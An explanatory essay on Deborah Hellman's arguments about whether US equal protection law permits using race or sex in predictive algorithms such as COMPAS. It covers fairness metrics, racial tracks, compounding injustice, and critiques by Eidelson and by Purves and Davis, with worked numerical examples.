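# Deborah Hellman on anticlassification and the use of race and sex in algorithms

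## The rule against classifying by race or sex, and why designers leave these traits out

Deborah Hellman, a law professor and philosopher at the University of Virginia, argues that American equal protection law does not forbid every use of race inside a predictive algorithm. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she adds that designers who assume otherwise make their tools less accurate and less fair than they could be. She takes the doctrine roughly as it stands, rather than arguing that the Supreme Court has misread the Constitution on race and should reverse itself.

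Hellman calls the legality of such uses an "open question" and limits her argument to constitutional law and to race. She says sex would need a related but somewhat different analysis.

### What equal protection law restricts

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. Nearly every law sorts people, so the clause cannot require states to treat everyone alike. States let people drive at sixteen but not at fifteen, and they license only those would-be lawyers who pass the bar exam. Courts become suspicious only when a law involves one of a short list of protected traits, which includes race and sex.

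Disparate treatment means treating people differently on the basis of a protected trait. An explicit racial classification normally counts, whatever the reason for it. In 1989 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Richmond, Virginia, that required city contractors to subcontract 30% of a contract's value to minority-owned businesses, despite the city's good intentions. Choosing a neutral-looking trait in order to sort people by race also counts.

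Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a neutral rule, and it does not by itself violate the Constitution. *Racial Justice in the Age of Diversity* recounts that since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a challenger has had to show a discriminatory purpose. Officials must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to the group and not merely "in spite of" it. Some statutes are stricter. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires an employer to have a good enough reason for a screening test that shuts out one racial group more than another.

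Racial classifications by any level of government face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Sex classifications need only serve important objectives and be substantially related to achieving them, but laws can still fail this lower standard. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had defended the law with arrest figures for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures, since police might arrest a reckless young man but escort a reckless young woman home.

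The constitutional rule binds governments, while private companies answer to statutes. These statutes cover only the private actors they specify, and they sometimes protect traits that the Constitution does not, such as disability. Hellman uses constitutional law because her main example is the risk score that states and localities use in deciding whom to release on bail or parole. Her conclusion therefore does not automatically apply to a private employer's hiring software.

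### Two readings of equality

American constitutional scholars have given two answers to why sorting people by race is suspect. Some read the Equal Protection Clause as prohibiting government from classifying people by race, whatever the purpose (anticlassification), while others read it as prohibiting government from keeping disadvantaged groups in a lower position (antisubordination). Driver (2024), in *The Strange Career of Antisubordination*, treats the dispute between these readings as central to interpreting the clause.

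Owen Fiss first set out the antisubordination reading as a formal theory in his 1976 article *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause*. He proposed, in words that Driver quotes, that the clause forbids state laws and practices that worsen or perpetuate "the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group". He called this the group-disadvantaging principle, and he openly wanted to stop judges from using the rival theory against the affirmative action programs of the day. In *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, Balkin and Siegel (2003) credited Fiss with founding the tradition. They described its central idea as the view that guarantees of equal citizenship mean little in a deeply stratified society, so the law should reform the institutions that keep historically oppressed groups in a lower social position.

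The two readings often agree. Segregated schools both sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior, so *Brown v. Board of Education* comes out the same way on either reading. They disagree about measures meant to help a disadvantaged group. Suppose a public law school counts being Black in an applicant's favour in order to admit more Black students. On the anticlassification reading, the school does what the rule forbids as soon as it considers race, and its motive matters only as an attempted justification. On Fiss's reading, the policy's legality depends on whether it pushes a disadvantaged group further down, and he thought it plainly did not.

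The readings also disagree in the opposite case. If the school adopts a race-blind test that most Black applicants fail, the school has classified nobody by race, yet the test may entrench the hierarchy that worried Fiss. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* contrasts his principle directly with *Washington v. Davis*, which stopped courts from correcting such effects unless a statute or regulation required it.

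Driver warns that antisubordination does not always support affirmative action. Justice Douglas in 1974, and Justice Thomas many times since, argued that racial preferences stamp their beneficiaries as inferior, which is an antisubordination argument for striking them down. So a designer who wants to use race to benefit a disadvantaged group cannot assume that replacing anticlassification with antisubordination would allow it.

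In 2016, Hellman's *Two Concepts of Discrimination* recast this debate by separating two ideas of discrimination. On the comparative idea, discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as equals. On the noncomparative idea, it is wrong because it fails to treat a person as she is entitled to be treated. The law professor Aziz Huq, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2017, highlighted her analogy with grading. A teacher can grade students against one another on a curve or grade each against a fixed standard. Anticlassification resembles the fixed standard because it gives each person a right to have the government ignore her race. The government breaches that right whenever race plays a part in its decision, however anyone else fared.

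Kenneth Simons (2016), in *Discrimination Is a Comparative Injustice*, objected that discrimination by definition involves unjustified distinctions between people, so a noncomparative version makes no sense. Hellman (2016), in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, replied that he was conflating how people phrase a complaint, what value a right serves, and what makes the treatment wrong. For example, legislators may have adopted a mandatory five-year sentence for some offence to reduce disparities between offenders, which is a concern with equality, but whether a particular offender got the right sentence depends on the rule alone. Similarly, on the anticlassification view, the rejected white applicant notices the wrong because others got in, but her treatment is wrong because the university considered her race.

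That reply seems right for a strict anticlassification rule. A university that weighed every applicant's race would break the rule even if everyone's chances stayed the same. Hellman's article describes the two concepts without choosing between them, but the choice matters a good deal for algorithms. On the noncomparative view, a judge could condemn a tool after reading its list of inputs. On the comparative view, the judge would have to find out how the tool treats each group relative to the others, which is hard to measure.

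### The COMPAS dispute

The standard illustration is COMPAS, a tool built by Northpointe that courts and parole boards use to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. It turns the answers to 137 questions, none of them about race, into a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of roughly ten thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what those people did over the next two years. Huq (2019) reports in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* that, among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found the tool had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher-risk.

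Those were false positives, cases where the tool flagged people who lacked the trait it was predicting. COMPAS made the opposite mistake, a false negative, more often with white defendants, giving low scores to people who did reoffend. Northpointe answered that ProPublica was using the wrong measure. Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, so a given score indicated about the same risk for both groups. This property is called predictive parity.

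Both sides could be right about the numbers. Hellman shows how with an invented medical test, given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, test positive | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, test positive (false positive) | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, test negative (false negative) | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, test negative | 14 | 57 |

A positive result is correct for 75% of the Greens who get one and 76% of the Blues, and a negative result is correct for 70% of the Greens who get one and 72% of the Blues. The test is therefore even-handed by Northpointe's standard. Among healthy patients, however, it wrongly flags 59% of Greens and only 8% of Blues. Among sick patients, it misses 9% of Greens and 58% of Blues. The dispute over COMPAS is about the same kind of disparity, with reoffending in place of sickness, though the differences there are smaller.

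Better engineering would not remove the conflict, short of perfection. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that a tool cannot in general equalise both the accuracy of its scores and its error rates when the groups have different base rates, meaning different underlying frequencies of the trait. The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be a group's base rate and *v* the share of its positive results that are correct. Then:

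false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same *v* and the same false negative rate, a difference in *p* forces their false positive rates apart. The ways out are equal base rates or a test that makes no mistakes. In Hellman's example 66% of Greens are sick and 38% of Blues. In Northpointe's own sample the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. (Such records count arrests and not crimes, so part of the gap may reflect where police look.)

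### Belief, action and the balance of errors

Designers cannot have both kinds of parity, and the choice is usually framed as a contest between two definitions of fairness. Hellman thinks this framing is a mistake. With predictive parity, a judge can know how confident to be in a score without knowing the person's race. That bears on what to believe, but fairness mostly concerns what to do, which also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in the house, and the doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the shots anyway, because untreated rabies kills. Likewise, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial.

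Belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests, and Hellman concedes part of the point. A score that exaggerates risk for one group will lead officials to detain too many of its members. She answers that whether the score overstates or understates a group's risk matters more than whether it is less accurate for that group. This seems correct, but it makes accuracy relevant to fairness again.

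Hellman would rather look at the balance between the two kinds of error. Her measure, error ratio parity, holds when the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is the same for each group. In the table above, the ratio is about 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues. The ratio matters because it can express a rule for making decisions. William Blackstone's maxim that ten guilty people should escape before one innocent person suffers expresses how much proof a criminal conviction needs. If courts applied Blackstone's ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants, nobody would doubt that this was disparate treatment.

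However, a table of results does not show which rule produced it. If police arrest the first hundred people they meet on the street, and then a hundred people against whom they have strong evidence, the same standard of proof will produce very different proportions of errors in the two batches. Similarly, if the data indicate that one group reoffends more, a tool with a single cut-off will flag more of its members, both rightly and wrongly. Hellman accepts this criticism, which Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel had made in the technical literature, so she treats a lack of error ratio parity as a sign of unfairness, not proof of it.

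Hellman argues that the ratio is useful even though anyone can see that the base rates differ, because it shows who bears the burden of that difference. It therefore gives officials a reason to spend money on checking whether biased policing has skewed the data. It also gives them a reason to ask whether using accurate data compounds an earlier injustice, as when a tool counts leaving school early against people the state sent to bad schools. Hellman treats these as reasons to investigate and to hesitate, and does not claim that they show a tool is unfair.

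Huq instead proposes judging a criminal justice algorithm by the net burden it places on a racial minority, counting both the people it scores and everyone else it affects, including potential victims of crime. This approach resembles antisubordination. Hellman objects that a benefit to other Black people cannot make up for unfairness to the Black defendants the tool scored, and she compares only the scored groups.

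### Why designers leave race out

Hellman reads the law as leaving designers free to aim for predictive parity, error ratio parity, or some mixture. Each choice has foreseeable racial effects, but a designer who makes it in spite of those effects has not committed disparate treatment. A more accurate tool would ease the conflict between the two measures, since it would make fewer errors of both kinds and narrow the gap between groups. An obvious way to improve accuracy is to give the tool more information, including race, but designers leave race out.

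Designers sometimes leave race out, as Northpointe did. Chicago's list of people at risk of involvement in shootings did not explicitly use race or gender either, but critics still condemned it for directing police attention disproportionately at African American men. Designers may also drop traits that predict differently for different races. Suppose that unstable housing is a strong predictor of reoffending for white defendants and a weak one for Black defendants. A tool that does not use race has to give unstable housing the same weight for everyone, so it will misjudge one group or the other. To avoid this, its designers may drop housing altogether and lose useful information about white defendants.

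Hellman's evidence that designers leave these traits out comes mainly from a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who called the practice common and mentioned the legal complications of using race explicitly. They know the field, but their statement is not based on a survey of developers. Designers certainly treat sex less uniformly. COMPAS took gender into account, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this in 2016. The belief that the law bars using race does seem widespread. Hellman would have designers keep the housing data and let race determine whether the tool uses it, which is the step they think the law forbids.

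## Whether using race or sex improves predictions, and when Hellman objects even if it does

A tool with racial tracks uses a person's race to decide which other traits to count, or how heavily to count them, and then compares everyone's score with the same cut-off. For example, it might count unstable housing for people of one race but not for people of another. Racial tracks can improve predictions only if some trait predicts the outcome better in one group than in another.

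Besides housing, Hellman gives two cases where that might happen. Sharad Goel and colleagues imagined designers who want to know whether defendants have sold drugs, because past sales predict future crime, but have only arrest and conviction records. If police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, a drug arrest will be a weaker sign of future crime for Black defendants than for white ones. Joshua Kroll and colleagues imagined a social network that detects fake profiles by looking for unusual names. Most of its users have European names, which come from a fairly small stock, so a unique name among them is suspicious. But unique names are common in Native American cultures, so the network would keep flagging real people.

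Race would serve a different purpose in each case. Drug arrests are a faulty record of what people did, and using race would correct for that. In the names example the data are accurate, but the majority is so large that a single model fits only the majority's naming habits.

All of these cases are hypothetical, and Hellman does not report how much accuracy any real tool would gain. An invented example can at least show what racial tracks would do if she is right about the pattern.

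### A worked example

Suppose a court has to assess 3,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants. In each group, 40% have trait H, say unstable housing, and 40% have trait E, say leaving school early. Having one trait doesn't change a defendant's chance of having the other. Among white defendants, 60% of those with H reoffend and 20% of those without it, while E makes no difference. Among Black defendants, E has the same effect that H has among white defendants, and H makes no difference. Overall, 36% of each group reoffends.

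A race-blind tool has to estimate one set of risks from all 4,000 people. Three quarters of them are white, so it estimates the risk at 50% for someone with H alone and only 30% for someone with E alone. The estimate is 60% for someone with both and 20% for someone with neither. If the court flags anyone with an estimated risk of 45% or more, it flags everyone with H and nobody else, which for Black defendants is no better than choosing people at random.

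If the tool uses racial tracks and the cut-off stays at 45%, nothing changes for white defendants, but the tool flags Black defendants who have E instead of those who have H.

| | White, either tool | Black, race-blind tool | Black, racial tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffends | 720 | 144 | 240 |
| Flagged, does not reoffend | 480 | 256 | 160 |
| Not flagged, reoffends | 360 | 216 | 120 |
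| Not flagged, does not reoffend | 1,440 | 384 | 480 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 33% | 60% | 33% |

Total errors fall from 1,312 to 1,120, and the two groups end up with the same error rates. A flag also becomes equally predictive for both groups, with 60% of flagged defendants in each reoffending. Under the race-blind tool, the figure was 60% for white defendants and 36% for Black defendants. Dropping both traits because they predict differently by race would be worse than either design. The tool would put everyone's risk at 36%, flag nobody, and miss all 1,440 people who reoffend.

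However, the change leaves some Black defendants worse off. The tool stops flagging the 240 who have H but not E and starts flagging the 240 who have E but not H. Of the newly flagged defendants, 96 would not have reoffended, and the tool would not have flagged a white defendant with the same traits.

The groups end up equal only because the example gives them the same base rate. If Black defendants instead reoffended at 70% with E and 30% without it (46% overall), racial tracks would still reduce total errors, from 1,332 to 1,140. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 40% to 22% and their false negative rate from 60% to 39%, bringing both closer to the rates for white defendants. But error ratio parity would get worse, because the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 0.75 for white defendants and would fall from 0.67 to 0.57 for Black defendants.

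Hellman expects greater accuracy to narrow this gap, but this example shows that it does not always do so. The ratio is also an odd measure, since the race-blind tool came fairly close to parity while being useless for Black defendants. (Flagging 40% of people at random also gives a ratio of 0.67.) This seems to be a problem with the ratio more than with racial tracks, but Hellman still cannot rely on accuracy alone to produce the kind of parity she favours.

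### What a gain in accuracy shows

Real gains could easily be smaller than this. In the example, H and E are equally common in both groups, so a race-blind tool cannot infer anyone's race from them. Real data include traits that correlate with race, such as neighbourhood, and a race-blind tool can use these to gain some of the accuracy that race would have added. Splitting the data by race also leaves fewer people for estimating each track, which is a particular problem for the smaller group.

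For sex, Hellman can cite an actual finding in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, a second article from 2020. Women commit fewer crimes than men, especially violent ones. In 2016 Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp found that a gender-neutral instrument, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, overestimates women's chance of reoffending unless whoever interprets the score considers women's own recidivism rates. Taking sex into account lowers the whole prediction for women without changing which traits count. A hypothetical case that Hellman takes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues is closer to tracks, because the best predictor differs by sex. A firm is choosing salespeople for its most lucrative clients. Managers' ratings predict future sales better for men, and past sales predict them better for women. An algorithm that used each person's sex would predict more accurately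 and improve the women's prospects.

The value of any improvement in prediction depends on the outcome the tool predicts, which in recidivism data is arrest. A federal study that Hellman cites followed people released from state prisons in 30 states in 2005. It found that police rearrested 87% of the Black prisoners and 81% of the white prisoners within nine years, a gap that differences in policing alone could produce.

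Suppose that 40% of each group commits a new crime, but police catch half of the white reoffenders and three quarters of the Black ones. Recorded recidivism will then be 20% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants. A tool that uses race will predict rearrest better than one that does not, by rating Black defendants 50% riskier for the same conduct. Racial tracks can correct for biased policing in the traits that a tool uses, such as drug arrests, but not in the outcome it predicts, because designers check their corrections against the same records. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, recommends predicting only arrests for serious violent crime, which biased policing is less likely to distort.

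The same problem arises in medicine. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, mentions hospitals that decide whom to help by predicting patients' future costs. Such a hospital will favour patients who are likely to use more healthcare over others who are equally sick, and the patients it favours are disproportionately white. Predicting costs more accurately would not help the patients it passes over.

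### Asking why a trait predicts

Hellman sometimes objects to using a prediction even when the data are sound and the prediction is accurate. She asks the reader to imagine Charles, whose childhood abuse has left him prone to violent outbursts. He commits a crime and later comes up for parole. If abuse victims are more likely to reoffend, an accurate tool will count the abuse against him, and he will stay in prison longer because somebody wronged him. Similarly, a life insurer might charge a woman more because her partner beats her and she is therefore more likely to die.

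Hellman thinks the state and the insurer have a reason not to compound the original wrong, even though neither committed it. She calls this the anti-compounding-injustice principle. Someone compounds an injustice if they make its effects worse and take the injustice, or its effects, as a reason for acting. A shopkeeper who opens near a competitor weakened by a robbery makes the competitor's position worse, but compounds the robbery only if it was the reason for opening there. Other reasons, such as the safety of the people Charles might hurt, can outweigh the principle.

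Her case for the principle rests mainly on the reader sharing her reaction to these examples, though she offers some evidence that other people share it. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied policymakers deciding whether car insurers could use credit scores, which predict claims quite well. Policymakers approved if they thought that careless people both mismanage money and drive badly. Those who thought that poor people have weak credit and file small claims that richer drivers don't bother with wanted to prohibit it. This shows that the reaction is common, but as Hellman says, that does not make it correct.

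Her principle gives courts an alternative to their usual question of how well sex predicts some other trait. It is often unclear what counts as predicting well. In the Oklahoma beer case, police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. Young men were about ten times as likely to be arrested, but the statistics were no reason to expect any particular young man to drive drunk.

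Hellman would ask why sex predicts the trait. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a law that preferred men to women as administrators of dead people's estates. At the time, men probably had more financial training on average. Catharine MacKinnon, a feminist legal scholar, pointed out that sex would predict financial skill better in an even more sexist society, where women had still less education. That would hardly make the law easier to justify. This is a strong argument that accuracy alone is not enough to justify using sex to make predictions.

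Courts applying the principle would ask whether past sex-based injustice plausibly explains the correlation, and then whether using sex would make that injustice worse. If both are true, the use is presumptively unconstitutional. This would explain why the Virginia Military Institute could not exclude women but could set different fitness standards for them. Few women wanted to attend, partly because they had grown up learning that military careers were for men, and excluding them made that injustice worse. Injustice is a less likely cause of differences in strength, and separate standards let more women in.

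Hellman admits that the Court has not explicitly relied on this principle and has allowed neutral traits to compound injustice. In 1979 it upheld a lifetime preference for veterans in Massachusetts civil service jobs, although the military had largely shut women out. She treats this as a reason for courts to revise the doctrine on sex, which goes beyond a careful reading of existing law.

### State v. Loomis

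In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged his sentence partly because the judge had consulted a COMPAS score that took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge, holding that using gender made the tool more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him. Loomis had argued only that the procedure violated due process, so the court did not decide whether the Equal Protection Clause allows a state to use sex in this way. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

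Hellman gives only a provisional answer. She is unsure whether past injustice explains why men commit more crime. The evidence linking testosterone to violence is conflicting, so it does not rule out injustice as a cause. Upbringing may explain the difference, but she doubts that every difference in how society raises boys and girls is unjust.

Hellman then assumes, for the sake of argument, that injustice is the cause, and asks whether using sex would compound it. The answer depends on how the tool uses sex. Designers can include sex among the traits that produce the score, or label people by sex in the data they use to develop the tool. Women will probably benefit from either method, because they reoffend less. She concludes that both are presumptively permissible.

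COMPAS used sex differently, by comparing women only with other women and men only with other men. Suppose a 30% risk of reoffending puts a woman in the riskiest tenth of women but a man in the middle of the men. On a ten-point scale, she might score 10 and he might score 5, although they are equally likely to reoffend. Hellman thinks this method is more likely to compound injustice against women and could therefore be unconstitutional. If she is right about its effects, Loomis was challenging a method that favours men. It is also hard to see how the method makes a tool more accurate, at least for a judge who takes the scores at face value.

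This conclusion depends heavily on which sex benefits. Hellman grants that men have suffered sex-based injustice too, but says most of it has harmed women. Yet if an unjust upbringing makes some men violent, a man who stays in prison longer because he is male is in much the same position as Charles. She could reply that the upbringing was not unjust, but she leaves that question open. She also notes that a complete analysis would have to consider whether using sex demeans anyone, which she regards as a separate wrong.

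### Eidelson's objection

Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong. He thinks other concerns explain why Hellman's examples are troubling. One is that people should avoid burdening those who are already badly off through no fault of their own. This concern applies to Charles, but it would apply equally if he had suffered an illness instead of abuse. Another is that an insurer who treats domestic violence as one more variable may seem to regard the violence as acceptable.

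Eidelson changes the parole example to argue that the past injustice itself adds nothing to what the state owes a prisoner. In the new version, the state gives prisoners a personality test that measures their propensity for violence. One prisoner does badly on it, and would have done better if nobody had abused him as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and the state does not care what caused the result. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. Much of the data algorithms use is like the personality test. Criminal history, for instance, would surely predict reoffending even if no injustice had affected who has a criminal record.

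Eidelson would look at the future instead. When race or gender tracks who is worse off in a society, people use it to guess at others' abilities, the people being judged adjust their ambitions to those guesses, and the pattern sustains itself. Accurate algorithms help sustain it, and he objects to that regardless of the history of the person they disfavour. He would not always favour the more generous decision, however. If a bank relaxed its lending criteria and many of the new Black borrowers lost their homes, the pattern might get worse, and he would then prefer the original criteria.

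Hellman agreed that these patterns are harmful, but replied that compounding an injustice is also wrong in itself, whatever it expresses. She suggested that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions.

The personality test is a serious problem for Hellman. On her definition, the state compounds the abuse because it holds an effect of the abuse against the prisoner. But almost any trait that predicts crime will, in some people, be the effect of an injustice, so her principle would count against almost every prediction to some degree and give designers little help in choosing between them. Eidelson concedes that his argument may not affect her account of direct sex discrimination, since a decision-maker who uses sex as a proxy does rely on an unjust pattern. Their disagreement therefore matters most for traits such as schooling and criminal history.

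### Whether the principle limits racial tracks

Hellman's two articles seem to conflict on race. In a footnote to the article on sex, she writes that states may not use race to predict recidivism, and that this prohibition helps prevent the compounding of injustice. But in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, she defends racial tracks in tools that predict recidivism. She could say that the footnote concerns tools that count race itself as a risk factor, whereas racial tracks use race only to choose which other traits to consider.

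That answer works for the first version of the worked example, in which race by itself predicts nothing, but not for the second. In the second version, a Black defendant with neither trait has a 30% risk of reoffending, and a white defendant with neither has a 20% risk. A tool that estimates each track separately will in effect add ten percentage points for being Black. If past injustice explains those ten points, adding them seems to violate the principle. Designers could keep the tracks and remove the ten points, but they would lose some of the accuracy the tracks were meant to provide.

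A track that only selects traits can also compound an injustice. In the worked example, suppose Black defendants left school early because state schools were bad. Racial tracks then make the tool flag 240 Black defendants it did not flag before, because of a trait that the state's own injustice produced. With drug arrests, the track has the opposite effect, because it gives less weight to a record that biased policing has inflated. To apply the principle, designers would have to find out why each trait predicts reoffending in each group, which they cannot learn from the correlations in their data.

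## Whether using race inside an algorithm is disparate treatment

A tool with racial tracks explicitly classifies people by race. Courts normally treat such classifications as disparate treatment and apply strict scrutiny, but in Part III of *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman argues that racial tracks may be an exception.

Hellman does not claim the same for racial thresholds. Suppose a tool labels white defendants high risk if they score six or more, and Black defendants only if they score eight or more. She agrees with the common view that these thresholds would trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it.

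Racial tracks, which use different traits to assess people of different races, are harder to classify. A tool that counts unstable housing only for white defendants plainly treats the races differently in one sense, but it also treats them alike in that it judges everyone only by traits that reach a set level of predictive power for people of their race. Hellman thinks existing cases leave room for describing this as treating the races alike.

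### The argument

Her reasoning has six steps:

1. Strict scrutiny applies to a racial classification only if the classification amounts to disparate treatment.
2. A racial classification amounts to disparate treatment only if its effect on people is proximate.
3. When race forms part of a generalization, relying on that generalization is disparate treatment only if it is a generalization about a racial group.
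4. Using race to decide whether unstable housing counts has no proximate effect, because race only determines which other facts the tool considers.
5. The tool relies on a generalization about what unstable housing indicates, given a person's race, and this is not a generalization about a racial group.
6. Racial tracks therefore may not be disparate treatment, and strict scrutiny may not apply.

Either the point about proximity or the point about generalizations would be enough on its own, so a critic has to defeat both.

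### The census and proximate effects

Hellman takes the idea of proximity from *Morales v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal district court in Texas considered whether the census may ask people their race. The census has collected racial information since 1790, and people who refuse to answer risk a substantial fine. The government argued that it needed the data to study health disparities and draw electoral districts, and that collecting information is not disparate treatment. The court upheld the question without considering whether the government's interests were compelling, so Hellman infers that it did not apply strict scrutiny.

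Census answers have large effects, since governments use them to draw districts and allocate resources. Hellman suspects that these effects do not trigger strict scrutiny because they are too remote from the census question. She thinks the same is true of racial tracks, where race determines whether the tool considers housing, housing affects the score, and the score affects what happens to the defendant.

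The court instead distinguished between collecting racial information and using it. That distinction does not support using racial tracks, because a tool that assigns a defendant to the Black track uses his race as well as recording it.

In *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, the philosophers Purves and Davis (2023) object to the premise with a case about two defendants awaiting sentencing for burglary. One is white and the other is Black, but their records are identical and include two convictions for drug possession. The tool scores white and Black defendants on separate tracks. The white track adds two points for each drug conviction, while the Black track adds one because police target Black Americans for drug arrests. The tool labels anyone with ten points high risk.

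| | White defendant | Black defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Points for all other traits | 6 | 6 |
| Points for two drug convictions | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |
| Label | High risk | Not high risk |

Race alone decides which label the defendant gets. Purves and Davis accept that the effects of using race are remote while designers are still choosing what goes on each track. But they think the effect is about as direct as it could be once a court runs the tool on a particular defendant. By contrast, nobody can trace what happens to a particular person back to a single census answer.

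Hellman could answer that race can affect a score without affecting it directly. Perhaps its effect is remote here because race enters the calculation early, with other traits in between. Purves and Davis anticipate this reply by imagining a tool that scores everyone on the same traits and then adjusts for race at the end, so that nothing comes between race and the final score. This tool produces the same scores as the tracks. Purves and Davis do not say whether a court would care about the order of the steps, but they think it cannot matter morally.

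Designers could produce the same labels by giving everyone two points per drug conviction and raising the cut-off for Black defendants by one point for each one. The Black defendant in the table would then have 10 points and face a cut-off of 12. If the law forbade this version but allowed the original, designers could avoid strict scrutiny by rewriting the formula.

A narrower definition of proximity would not help Hellman much, because it still would not separate the tools she defends from the ones she gives up. In discussing *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a promotion exam for firefighters, she stresses that the city's decision directly affected identifiable people. But designers choose both tracks and thresholds before they know whom the tool will score. Both choices also affect limited groups. A track changes the label only for people with certain traits, and a different threshold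 changes it only for people whose scores fall between the two cut-offs.

### Suspect descriptions and racial generalizations

Hellman's point about generalizations comes from cases in which police used race to look for a suspect. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), a crime victim in New York State described her attacker as a Black man, and police searched for him among the city's Black residents. A dissenting judge, whom Huq cites, wrote that police stopped more than two hundred non-white people, including women. In *Monroe v. City of Charlottesville* (2009), police asked young Black men for DNA samples after victims described a rapist as a young Black man. Federal appeals courts rejected the equal protection claims in both cases.

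Hellman explains these results by asking what the police were generalizing about. Officers who watch Black men more closely because they think Black men commit more crime are inferring something from race. Officers who follow a victim's description also generalize, but about how reliable witnesses are. She finds the same structure in racial tracks, where unstable housing is informative given the defendant's race, just as a witness's report is informative given the race it mentions.

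The courts' reasoning supports Hellman less than this suggests. In *Brown*, the court said that the plaintiffs had not identified any policy containing an express racial classification, because the police policy was to follow the description whatever race it mentioned. A tool with racial tracks does contain such a classification.

Purves and Davis object that racial tracks depend on a racial generalization, which has the form "members of group G have trait T with probability P". They distinguish this from an evidential generalization, which has the form "evidence E predicts trait T with probability P for members of group G". Hellman treats the generalization behind racial tracks as evidential.

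But the tool has to estimate how likely a particular defendant is to reoffend. To derive this estimate from the relationship between housing and reoffending, it also needs a statement about members of a racial group, such as "a white person with unstable housing will reoffend with probability P". Police do not need such a statement to conclude that a man who fits a description might be the suspect.

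Among defendants with unstable housing in the earlier worked example, 60% of white defendants reoffend, compared with 36% of Black defendants. The tool must rely on figures like these to give housing the right weight on each track.

Hellman does not appear to have published a reply. Her best reply is probably to define a racial generalization narrowly, as an inference from race alone. In the first version of the worked example, the algorithm uses race only in combination with housing or schooling, so it does differ from a tool that counts being Black as a risk factor.

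However, police profiles also combine race with other traits. Suppose officers stop Black drivers with out-of-state plates but not white drivers with such plates, because they believe the plates indicate drug smuggling only when the driver is Black. This is racial profiling even if race alone does not predict smuggling.

*Craig v. Boren* creates a similar problem. The Supreme Court treated Oklahoma's beer law as a sex classification, even though the state could have said that the law used sex only to decide whether being under 21 was a sign of drunk driving.

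Hellman's point, as she words it, covers only cases in which race forms part of a generalization. Purves and Davis take her to mean that disparate treatment always involves a racial generalization. On that reading, it would not be disparate treatment for a designer to raise the cut-off for Black defendants simply to even out the errors, without inferring anything from their race. Nor would it be disparate treatment for a university to favour Black applicants to make up for past discrimination. Hellman accepts that courts would apply strict scrutiny to both, and her own wording does not imply that either falls outside disparate treatment.

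### Other explanations of the police cases

Huq also thinks the suspect-description cases may help designers who want to use race, but for a different reason. He suggests that judges accept these descriptions because they rest on outside facts rather than on assumptions about racial types. A tool trained on crime data rests on facts about past crime, so the same reasoning might apply to it.

This would permit much more than Hellman wants. Past data could also be the basis for a tool that added points for being Black, or for a police profile based on arrest statistics. Huq himself doubts the analogy in a footnote, because an algorithm's data do not concern one specific crime.

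In 2001, the law professor R. Richard Banks argued that police officers who act on a description of a suspect's race are using a racial classification, so courts committed to colour-blindness should apply strict scrutiny. He also showed that courts follow colour-blindness only some of the time. If he is right, *Brown* and *Monroe* may be inconsistencies in the doctrine, and Hellman cannot safely derive a principle from them.

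Hellman acknowledges this risk, saying that she is looking for a rationale in doctrine that may not have a coherent one. She also warns that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either of her examples. It declined to hear *Brown* and *Monroe*, and when Chief Justice Roberts mentioned the census question about race in a 2019 opinion, he did not consider whether it was constitutional.

The Court could make the doctrine consistent by also applying strict scrutiny to suspect descriptions. Banks et al. (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, see the Court's growing embrace of colour-blindness as a threat even to voluntary efforts to make AI racially fair.

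### Which track a defendant would choose

Purves and Davis think that racial thresholds and racial tracks differ morally. If the cut-off is six for white defendants and eight for Black defendants, all white defendants who will not reoffend would prefer the Black cut-off, whatever is in their files, because it would reduce their chance of a false positive. Purves and Davis call this a counterfactual comparative disadvantage, meaning that the defendants are worse off than they would be under the other group's standard. Tracks need not have this effect. Some people in each group will lose, but the average member of each group can benefit.

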